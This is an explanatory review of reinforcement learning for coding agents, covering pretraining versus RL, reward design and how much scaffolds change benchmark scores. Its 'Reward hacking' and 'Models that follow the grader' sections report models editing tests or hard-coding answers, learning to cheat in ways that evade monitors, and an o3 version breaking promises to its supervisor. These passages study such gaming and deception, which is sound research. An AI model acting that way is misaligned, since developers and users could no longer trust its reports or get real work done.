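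### What these comparisons hold fixed

Most of this evidence comes from small open models trained to imitate stronger ones. The stronger models presumably acquired part of their skill through RL, so the 40 points that Peng and colleagues gained from imitation partly reflect RL that another company had already done. RL may matter much more for a model that has no stronger one to imitate, because it has to get those skills another way.

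Comparisons between commercial models cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the models differ in several other ways. The same problem can arise even when two models share a pretrained model. NVIDIA built both Nemotron-3-Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 from the same one, and they score 38.8% and 50.2% in OpenHands. But Cascade 2 added both new fine-tuning data and several new stages of RL, so the scores alone cannot show how much of the 11.4-point difference came from RL.

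### How pretraining changes what RL can add

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead of language so that they could control every stage of training. They first trained networks of 5 million to 1 billion weights from scratch to predict moves in human games from Lichess. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach each network to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the networks on chess puzzles with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, giving a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. After each correct move, the environment plays the opponent's reply, so a puzzle is a short task of several steps, though it involves no tools.

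The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted this formula to the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of test puzzles that the network solves in one attempt after RL.
- L is the pretraining loss, the network's error in predicting moves from human games it has not seen.
- N is the number of weights, and T is the number of tokens in pretraining.
- C is the computation spent on RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount.

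The function f gives the score at the reference amount of RL, and g gives the points gained each time RL computation grows tenfold. Pretraining improved both. Networks with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the magnitude of this rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more RL. Networks that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. The formula holds only while scores are well below their ceiling, because gains shrink as a network approaches it.

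A small fixed budget gave the best results when nearly all of it went to pretraining, because extra RL did not make up for a weaker start. As the budget grew, additional pretraining helped less, and the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% in a network of 20 million weights. The team repeated part of the study with a language model of 1 billion weights, starting RL from 14 points in its pretraining on mathematical text, and found the same two effects. Both studies are tiny by commercial standards, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the percentages.

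### Does RL go beyond the base model?

A higher score on one attempt can mean that the model solves new problems or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve on some attempts. Researchers separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the original models caught up and overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B original model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

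A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts, and after RL it solves one in half its attempts and never solves the other. RL has raised average pass@1 from 5% to 25%. With 64 attempts, however, the original model has a 96% chance of solving each problem (1 − 0.95⁶⁴), while the trained model almost certainly solves only one of them, so its average is about 50%.

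Yue and colleagues conclude that RL "sharpens" the model, making some solutions it could already produce more likely and dropping some rarer ones. They found that the RL-trained models' solutions were already plausible outputs of the original models. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve. To check for lucky guesses, they also read solutions to the hardest solvable questions in one benchmark. The original model had a valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, and the RL-trained model for 23.

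How much this matters depends on what counts as an ability. A model that finds a proof once in 128 attempts is able to prove the theorem in some sense, but the user needs a way to recognise the right attempt. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with enough attempts, so pass@k is informative only at values of k that are practical to run.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes the sharpening to the order of training. It reproduced the effect when RL followed supervised fine-tuning, but when RL started directly from the pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning had already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions, so RL had nothing left to discover. That cannot be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in their mathematics experiments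 and still saw the pass@k curves cross. The curves often crossed beyond k = 32, however, so the two results may be compatible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disputes Yue and colleagues' claim, for RL that follows a curriculum.

The chess study allows a closer look, because researchers can list every legal move and its probability. Pure sharpening has an exact form:

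π_RL(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^α, with α > 1

In the formula π_RL(a|s) ∝ π_SFT(a|s)^α, a is a move, s is the position, π_SFT gives the move probabilities after supervised fine-tuning, and π_RL gives them after RL. With α = 2, for example, two moves at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, so the favourite gains but the order of the moves stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that RL sharpened the networks on average, but the formula fitted only moderately well, and α varied widely between positions.

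On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the network's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the network already preferred, and did so more often as puzzles got harder. The two effects offset each other, which explains why pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger networks while pass@1 kept rising. A model that gets 100 attempts can still find a move with a 2% probability, so by the pass@k standard, even raising such unlikely moves looks like sharpening.

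The most recent results mostly support Yue and colleagues for questions that a model answers without tools:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a 14B Qwen3 model before and after 200 steps of RL. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.
- *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested factual recall. The RL-trained models led clearly up to 64 attempts, and the gap narrowed towards 256, so RL made facts easier to retrieve and added few new ones.
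- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a model can gain simply by learning to finish within its token limit. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model completed all eight of its attempts and got every one wrong. Eight attempts is a lenient test, since the original might have succeeded on the ninth, and even so RL rarely passed it.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives RL slightly more credit, attributing the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not make. It also cites Karan and Du, who came close to GRPO's results on 500 mathematics problems by sampling from a sharpened version of a base model's probabilities.

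Agents may differ, and Yue and colleagues suggested that interacting with an environment over many turns might overcome the limit. A search command or a failed test gives an agent information that its weights do not contain, so learning when to ask for it could let the agent solve new tasks. The small agents in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* kept their lead as the number of attempts grew. The evidence on real software issues is thinner. Yang and colleagues found that pass@4 in OpenHands rose from 64.2% to 65.0% after agentless RL, but four attempts are far fewer than the number at which the curves crossed in mathematics.

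## How does the choice of reward change what an agent learns?

In RL, the reward is the only information about a rollout's success that reaches the model's weights. Two rollouts of the same task with equal rewards get equal advantages, even if one fixed the bug and the other passed the tests by luck. The choice of reward therefore affects both how fast an agent improves and which habits it picks up.

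### Four kinds of reward

The simplest reward is 1 if a task's tests pass and 0 if they fail. It needs an environment in which the code runs, and tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one. Programming and mathematics with known answers come closest to meeting these conditions. Even there, the reward is sparse because it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. The tests can also be wrong. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests taken from GitHub are often too specific, and that some have nothing to do with the issue. A correct fix can therefore earn 0, and a wrong fix can earn 1 if the tests are incomplete.

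A test suite also doesn't measure how the agent got its result. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper on selection among AI agents, models an automated scorer as rewarding task completion in every situation. People might reward the same action in most situations but object to it when it means breaking a rule.

Scores for intermediate steps help with credit assignment. They need a measure of progress, such as the number of tests that pass so far, and they suit long tasks with natural subgoals. The danger is that the agent collects points without finishing. If every newly passing test earns a point, an agent can break a test, repair it and earn the point again. One remedy is to reward only the change in a progress measure Φ:

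step reward = Φ(after the step) − Φ(before the step)

The agent now loses as much reward for breaking the test as it earns for repairing it. Over a whole rollout, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the step rewards add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and leaving a state and returning to it earns nothing. This doesn't help if Φ measures the wrong thing.

A learned reward model is a second neural network, trained on rollouts with known results to predict how good a new rollout is. It can score rollouts without a sandbox and rank one failed attempt above another. But it may score inaccurately on rollouts unlike its training examples, and RL changes the agent until it produces such rollouts. RL also reinforces whatever the reward model overrates, so the model's errors don't simply average out.

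A rubric is a written list of criteria that a general-purpose language model uses to judge an agent's work. It requires people who can describe good work and a model that can recognise it. Rubrics can cover tasks that no test can check, such as writing a research report or a tactful email. They fail when an answer satisfies the wording of the criteria but not their intent, or when it persuades the judge without being good. Judging models have this weakness with or without a rubric, as with the browser agent that Peng and colleagues trained.

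### Adding a learned score to the tests

Shum and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, combined test results with a learned reward model for repairing software. The model, SWE-RM, has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them at a time. It reads a complete repair session and answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the issue. The score comes from the probabilities it gives the two answers:

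Score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.75. SWE-RM was trained on sessions of Qwen3-Coder and Claude models running in the OpenHands scaffold, each labelled by its test results. It therefore learned from the same kind of evidence that it supplements. It presumably adds information because it was trained on many repositories, so one faulty test suite has little influence.

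Developers often judge a reward model by letting it pick the best of several attempts. Two of the team's early versions did this about equally well, raising the resolve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When the team used them as the reward in RL, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Picking the best attempt only requires the reward model to score that attempt highest, whereas RL uses all the scores.

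Two other measures showed the difference. The version that collapsed had an AUC 0.095 lower, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful session scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Its calibration error, which measures how far scores are from actual success rates, was about three times as large. When calibration is good, about 90% of sessions scoring 0.9 are correct. Good calibration took a lot of data. A version trained on 500 examples had seven times the calibration error of one trained on 100,000.

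The hybrid reward in the final experiment is

- r = 1 + Score, if the tests pass
- r = −0.5 + Score, if the agent did not finish
- r = Score, otherwise

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so a fix that passes earns between 1 and 2, and a finished fix that fails earns between 0 and 1. The score can rank fixes within each group, but it can't lift a failure above a success.

The gain is clearest when all eight finished attempts in a group fail. With tests alone, every advantage is zero. Suppose SWE-RM gives seven of them 0.1 and a near miss 0.6. GRPO would then give the near miss an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same as if the near miss had been the only success. But if the eighth attempt had scored 0.11, dividing by the standard deviation would have produced the same advantages, and a meaningless difference would have changed the weights just as much. The actual training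 used GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

It trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights in OpenHands with four different rewards, then gave each version one attempt per issue. On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reward led to a resolve rate of 54.8% and tests alone to 51.8%, a difference of 15 issues. With tests alone, the model improved slowly and levelled off early. With the learned score alone, it improved quickly at first but then fell behind, probably because nothing corrected the reward model's errors. The team also tested the four versions on other benchmarks (scores in per cent):

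| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Learned score only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Badly calibrated score only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The hybrid beats tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on each benchmark. Each margin is not much larger than run-to-run variation, but all of them favor the hybrid. The more important result is in the bottom row, where a bad reward model halved the Terminal Bench score relative to tests alone. A poor reward therefore lowered scores much more than a refined one raised them. By comparison, the three rewards that Peng and colleagues tried gave nearly equal results.

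### Charging the agent for time

Ordinary RL treats every action as if it took the same time. That is a poor fit for agents that do machine-learning work, because they write scripts that load data and train other models, and one script may run for a minute and another for hours. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, instead maximise the long-run reward per unit of time:

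ρ = expected total reward / expected total time

Their algorithm replaces the reward r of each script with a relative reward, r − ρ̂δ, where δ is the time the script took and ρ̂ is an estimate of the reward rate. The subtracted term penalizes scripts in proportion to the time they take. ρ̂ should equal the best achievable rate, but that rate isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from stored past scripts and keeps updating it.

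Suppose script A scores 0.80 in 10 minutes and script B scores 0.82 in 60 minutes. With no penalty for time, B looks better. B's rate is 0.82/60, or about 0.014 per minute, and that becomes the new penalty per minute. A's relative reward, which is its score minus the time penalty, is now 0.80 − 0.14 = 0.66 and B's is zero, so A looks better. A's rate of 0.08 per minute becomes the next penalty. A's relative reward is then zero and B's is −3.98, so A still looks better and the penalty stops changing. Tian and Yang prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure reaches the best rate if each estimate is exact, and stays near it if the estimates are close.

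They applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B, which repeatedly improved its own earlier scripts. Within the same time budget, the model earned 19.2% more reward than with ordinary RL on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, with gains on 20 of 22 tasks. It earned 85.7% more on NanoGPT, a language-model training task. The model learned to write scripts that reached good results sooner.

However, a fixed time budget suits this objective. Someone who wants the most accurate result and doesn't mind waiting would choose script B. A scaffold can also save time by stopping slow scripts, but a time limit alone doesn't teach the model to write faster ones.

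### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the task as intended. A coding agent might write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, or edit the tests. If such a rollout earns the same reward as a real success, the training algorithm cannot distinguish between them.

Weak tests make this more likely because they let more shortcuts through, and hard tasks make the problem worse. If two of 64 attempts at a difficult bug fix it and six find a shortcut past the tests, all eight earn a reward of 1 and the same positive advantage, so the shortcut gets about three times as much reinforcement as the repair. If the task is impossible, perhaps because its tests contradict its instructions, only cheating earns any reward. Developers who look for tasks that their model rarely solves will collect some impossible ones by accident.

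Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The bad rewards taught the model to cheat on graded tasks, but the habit was tied to the presence of grading. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, the model did no worse than the ordinary one, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by adding a prompt that announced a grade and making a grader clearly visible.

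Developers harden verifiers mainly by removing shortcuts, as Song and colleagues did when they blocked the commands that could reveal the official fix. Removing impossible tasks also helps, because an agent can earn reward on them only by cheating.

Adding a second source of reward protects against shortcuts less than it seems to. In SWE-RM's formula, a shortcut that passes the tests still earns at least 1, the most an honest failure can earn. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analyses which patterns of thought training would select in a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. Because the two are added, a habit can spread by raising either one.

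Developers can also punish cheating when a monitor detects it. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models then sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the example with 64 attempts, if the monitor catches five of the six shortcuts, the sixth keeps its full reward, and training reinforces whatever made it hard to detect.

### Models that follow the grader

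A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever the grader rewards behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then attempted the same tasks. The more their behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's preference, the more the model was seeking reward. The team did not put these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them there or recognise a test.

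The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one RL run without safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish. An earlier version broke it 40% of the time after fine-tuning on documents about a grader that rewards completion, and 24% after fine-tuning on documents about a grader that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the large drop came from the documents about rewarding honesty.

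The same trend appeared across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless preferences, such as double quotation marks, though it was weaker in some than in others. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the effect stayed flat or changed much less, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to any document. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

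A model can also be wrong about what its grader rewards. OpenAI found elaborate reasoning about grading by the end of capabilities-focused RL. It notes that a model may recognise a safety test but still conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

These results make RL's contribution harder to measure. Benchmarks have graders too, so part of a gain in score could come from the agent getting better at anticipating what a grader checks, and that part might not carry over to ungraded work. The size of this effect in ordinary coding benchmarks is unknown.

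### Why varied training favours general strategies

An equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, helps to explain how a habit spreads in training. In its simplest form, when only selection is at work, the change in the share of rollouts that show a trait is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward:

change in share ∝ mean(s × r) − mean(s) × mean(r)

Here s is 1 if a rollout shows the trait and 0 if not, and r is the rollout's reward. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the agent ran the reproduction script in both successes and two failures. The covariance between running the script and reward is 2/8 − (4/8 × 2/8) = 0.125, so running it becomes more common. For opening the README, the covariance is zero.

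*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models by rewarding output quality and varying how common an unrelated trait was among the good outputs. Traits spread when they accompanied good outputs and declined when they accompanied poor ones, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in no outputs could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team checked it against actual RL runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

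If an agent gets 10,000 updates on a single environment, a trick that works only there can benefit from all of them. If developers spread the same updates evenly over 1,000 environments, each such trick gets only ten, but a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of the same idea, finds that the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be before that reasoning dominates. The required variety grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity.

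The argument requires that what a model learns in one environment carries over to others, and it also applies to useful abilities. As a reader commented on *Physics of RL*, arithmetic generalises well too and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen habits such as reading error messages carefully, for the same reason that it may strengthen attention to graders. The o3 results are broadly consistent with the argument but don't test the prediction, because they compare earlier and later stages of one run rather than narrow and varied training.

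### Engineering before the agent runs

Before an agent trains, someone has to define progress, set the penalty for unfinished work, decide how heavily to penalize time spent, and close the loopholes. Training an agent by RL therefore moves much of the engineering from run time to training time. Sometimes the same component can be used at either stage. Shum and colleagues also used SWE-RM in a scaffold, to choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which raised its resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% without changing its weights. When SWE-RM was part of the reward, it changed the weights of another model, which then needed only one attempt. That model's performance is due partly to RL and partly to the people who built SWE-RM.

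Supporters of learning reply that this effort is useful many times over, because the trained model applies what it learned to every later task. Some evidence suggests that the benefits of good rewards do spread this widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of scenarios rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training only on health scenarios improved results outside health, and training without any health or science scenarios improved results on health.

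A model can also learn a bad habit from a flawed verifier, and that habit can then appear in every product that uses the model. Removing it may take another round of training, while an engineer can correct a bad rule in a scaffold by editing a file. A scaffold's tools and checks can be reused with the next model. Rewards and environments can be reused too, but the new model has to be trained with them before it benefits.

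## How much does a score change when only the scaffold changes?

Studies of how much an agent's score changes when only the scaffold changes have produced results that seem to conflict. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown et al., 2026) found that, at a given price, scaffolds explained more of the variation between agents than models did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) found that the scaffold explained 0.29% of the variance in its results and the model 2.65%. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the two teams compared and how they counted.

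### Leaderboard data and a controlled grid

Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of agents' accuracy and costs on tests of programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. On each benchmark, HAL typically runs models in both a general-purpose scaffold and one that engineers wrote for that benchmark. Across 18 models, the same accuracy cost up to about 100 times less in the benchmark-specific scaffold. The team estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in the most extreme cases changing the scaffold cut costs as much as two years of progress would.

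To compare scaffolds with models, the team predicted each score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. It expressed scores as logits, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy p, because a point is harder to gain near the top of the scale. Going from 94% to 95% adds 0.19 to the logit, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. The prediction had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so it accounted for about half of the variation. Adding a term for each scaffold improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model.

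That result concerns performance at a given price. More capable models usually cost more, so controlling for cost has probably removed part of the difference between models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed the same leaderboard task by task, without controlling for cost. They found about a 50% probability that overall performance varied more between models than between scaffolds, but an 84% probability that the scaffold had more influence than the model on which particular tasks an agent solved. An agent given a new scaffold can therefore solve some new tasks and fail others it used to solve, with little change in its total score.

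Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, ran a controlled experiment. They repaired an existing benchmark of long software tasks, then ran three open models on all 642 tasks in three scaffolds, with 50 minutes per task. The resolve rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

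For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between scaffolds was statistically significant, at 1.7 points. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds. The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold (some models suit some scaffolds better than others) for 0.36%. The remaining 65.0% was variation between individual attempts that none of these factors explains.

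### How the variance shares work

Researchers calculate such shares by running every model in every scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of medical agents, write the average score of one run as

y_mhσ = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhσ

- m is the model, h the scaffold and σ the run.
- μ is the mean of all scores.
- α_m is how far the model's own average lies from μ.
- β_h is how far the scaffold's own average lies from μ.
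- γ_mh is the interaction, the part of a pair's average score that the first three terms do not predict.
- ε_mhσ is how far a single run lies from the average of its pair.

If every model runs equally often in every scaffold, squaring each term and adding up the squares over all runs splits the total variation exactly:

SS_total = SS_model + SS_scaffold + SS_interaction + SS_runs

The scaffold's share is SS_scaffold / SS_total.

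In an invented example with one run per model-scaffold pair, two models score 90 and 88 in scaffold X, and 70 and 68 in scaffold Y. The mean of the four scores is 79. The scaffold averages are 89 and 69, each 10 points from the mean, so the scaffold sum of squares is 4 × 10² = 400. The model averages are 80 and 78, each 1 point from the mean, so the model sum of squares is 4 × 1² = 4. Both models score 20 points lower in Y than in X, so there is no interaction. The scaffold therefore explains 400/404, or 99%, of the variance.

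If the second model instead scores 40 in X and 20 in Y, the mean is 55. The scaffold averages, 65 and 45, are still 10 points from the mean, so SS_scaffold is still 400. But the model averages are now 80 and 30, so SS_model = 4 × 25² = 2,500, and the scaffold explains 400/2,900, or 14%. Moving from Y to X adds 20 points to each model's score in both versions. The scaffold's share fell because the two models now differ more from each other.

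The scaffold's share of the variance also depends on whether it is calculated from single attempts or average scores. Dan and colleagues used single attempts, each of which either succeeds or fails, so task difficulty and luck account for nearly all of the variance and the scaffold for 0.29%. Averaging over the 642 tasks removes most of the variation from difficulty and luck. In the nine average scores in the table above, which come from the same experiment, the model accounts for about 80% of the variance, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

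### Which models and scaffolds are in the grid

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result with the same kind of grid. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. Going from the weakest scaffold to the strongest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one scaffold changed them by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

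| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models × 3 scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separated |
| Dan and colleagues, 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% | not separated |
| Wang and colleagues, 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The first two rows are calculated from the average scores in each paper, and the third is the average that Wang and colleagues report over four kinds of medical task.

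Two design choices raised the scaffold's share in the first row. Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which keeps SS_model small. They also designed the three scaffolds to differ. The weakest had wordy tool descriptions, no way to shorten a long history and no retries after errors, while the strongest added checks at every step and the ability to return to an earlier state. They don't claim that the ratio of 7.8 holds beyond long tasks and models of similar ability. It is relevant to a developer choosing between near-equal models, but it is a poor guide for comparing models a generation apart.

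Wang and colleagues' data contain a real case like the invented example. They ran five open models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On questions about long patient histories, the variance across scaffolds was 0.64 times the variance across models. When they counted only three of the models, the ratio rose to 1.45. Leaving out two models therefore changed which factor appeared to matter more, although the scaffolds were the same.

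Scores differ less between finished products than between Zhang and colleagues' custom scaffolds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode with their default settings. None of the three led consistently. On a set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, though Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions at each step. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares Codex, OpenHands and Pi with mini-swe-agent on 58 chains of coding requests, using four models. The larger scaffold was reliably worse in five of the 12 pairings and reliably better in none.

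### Weak baselines and poor connections

The size of a gap also depends on the scaffold used as the baseline. In HAL's general-purpose scaffold, a model takes every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. Zhang and colleagues quote HAL results on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. These gaps could mean that SWE-agent is very good or that the general scaffold is poorly suited to software repair. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline and that the specialist scaffolds may be too closely fitted to their benchmarks to help elsewhere. Hardy and colleagues add that each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, so one poor choice can affect the results a lot.

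A low score can come from the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a benchmark, rather than from the scaffold itself. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who saw only the first score would have wrongly blamed the scaffold.

### Unfinished answers

A scaffold can also lower a score by keeping the agent from answering. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents answered the clinical calculations and the questions about patient histories, and how well they scored on the questions that agents in every scaffold had answered. In nine of ten combinations of model and task type, answer rates varied more between scaffolds than scores on the shared questions did. The rates differed by up to 54 points, while the scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points. With one model, agents in a scaffold called ZeroClaw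 hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation attempts.

A similar cause probably explains part of the clearest loss in Liu and Han's study, where OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B. Developers cap the length of a single model response, and when this model hit the cap, Claude Code asked it to continue but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the cap increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain just short of statistical significance.

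These differences matter to users of the agent, because a missing answer is no better than a wrong one. But an engineer can often fix them with one setting, so they are weak evidence of how well a scaffold guides a model through a problem.

### Effects that depend on the model

OpenCode also had the largest lead in Liu and Han's study. On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 in each of two runs in OpenCode, and 21 and 20 in mini-swe-agent, an average lead of 14 percentage points. On the 445 easier tasks, its scores in the two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points. A scaffold can therefore help one model on one set of tasks, harm another model, and have an average effect near zero.

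The interaction term measures how much a scaffold's effect differs between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) estimates it for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, by modelling the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) that an agent answers correctly. One scaffold raises the log-odds by 1.285 for the study's reference model, which multiplies its odds of success by about 3.6. For the Haiku model, the interaction term is −2.129, so the same scaffold lowers the log-odds by 0.844 and multiplies the odds by about 0.43. On a second selection of the data, the scaffold made almost no difference to the reference model, so even the direction of such effects needs checking on other tasks.

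Interactions between model and scaffold can also reorder a leaderboard. Gundlach and colleagues compared model rankings under two scaffolds on GAIA and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.17. This means that two models keep their order with probability (1 + τ)/2, or about 58%, compared with 50% by chance. On another HAL benchmark, SciCode, the order mostly stayed the same. Wang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and task type, and the best scaffold had a clear advantage over the runner-up in only two.

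For someone who has already chosen a model, the relevant share of the variance is the scaffold's plus the interaction's. That sum is 24% of the variance in Wang and colleagues' study and about 20% of the variance between average scores in Dan and colleagues' grid. These figures are much closer together than 12% and 0.29%.

### Scores near the ceiling

Two of the models in Dan and colleagues' experiment solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could have added more than about 4 points to their scores. When scores are this high, a small difference in score can correspond to a proportionally larger difference in failures. Kimi K3 failed about 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode. Part of that difference arose because both scaffolds put a different version of the Node program on the agent's path from the one the grader used, which caused five of Kimi K3's failures in Pi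 and two in OpenCode.

The team also reports results on 51 hard tasks, selected because models often failed them. Depending on the scaffold, Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44, and Inkling solved 21 to 32. The gap between scaffolds is wider than on the full set for Inkling and just as narrow for GLM-5.3.

Scores close to the maximum can't explain all of the small effects, because Liu and Han found that no scaffold was consistently best even on their 45 hardest tasks, where most models solved fewer than 60%. Scaffold effects are also hard to measure when almost every attempt fails. On Wang and colleagues' clinical data workflows, success rates were mostly below 10%, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 40% of the variance, slightly more than the choice of model did.

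### Noise between runs

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Many published comparisons run each agent only once, so they can't separate the scaffold's effect from chance. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs with nothing changed and counted how many tasks switched between success and failure. On the 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% switched when the scaffold changed, the same as when nothing changed, and 26% switched when the model changed.

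The problem is severe with small test sets. Two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six of them, and only those six can show which scaffold is better. If the scaffolds were equally good, all six would favour the same one with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3%, so even that result would be barely significant. With 445 tasks, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. A single run can still give a misleading result on a larger test. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run through the 445 tasks, its scores in all three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have counted as significant if Liu and Han had done only that run.

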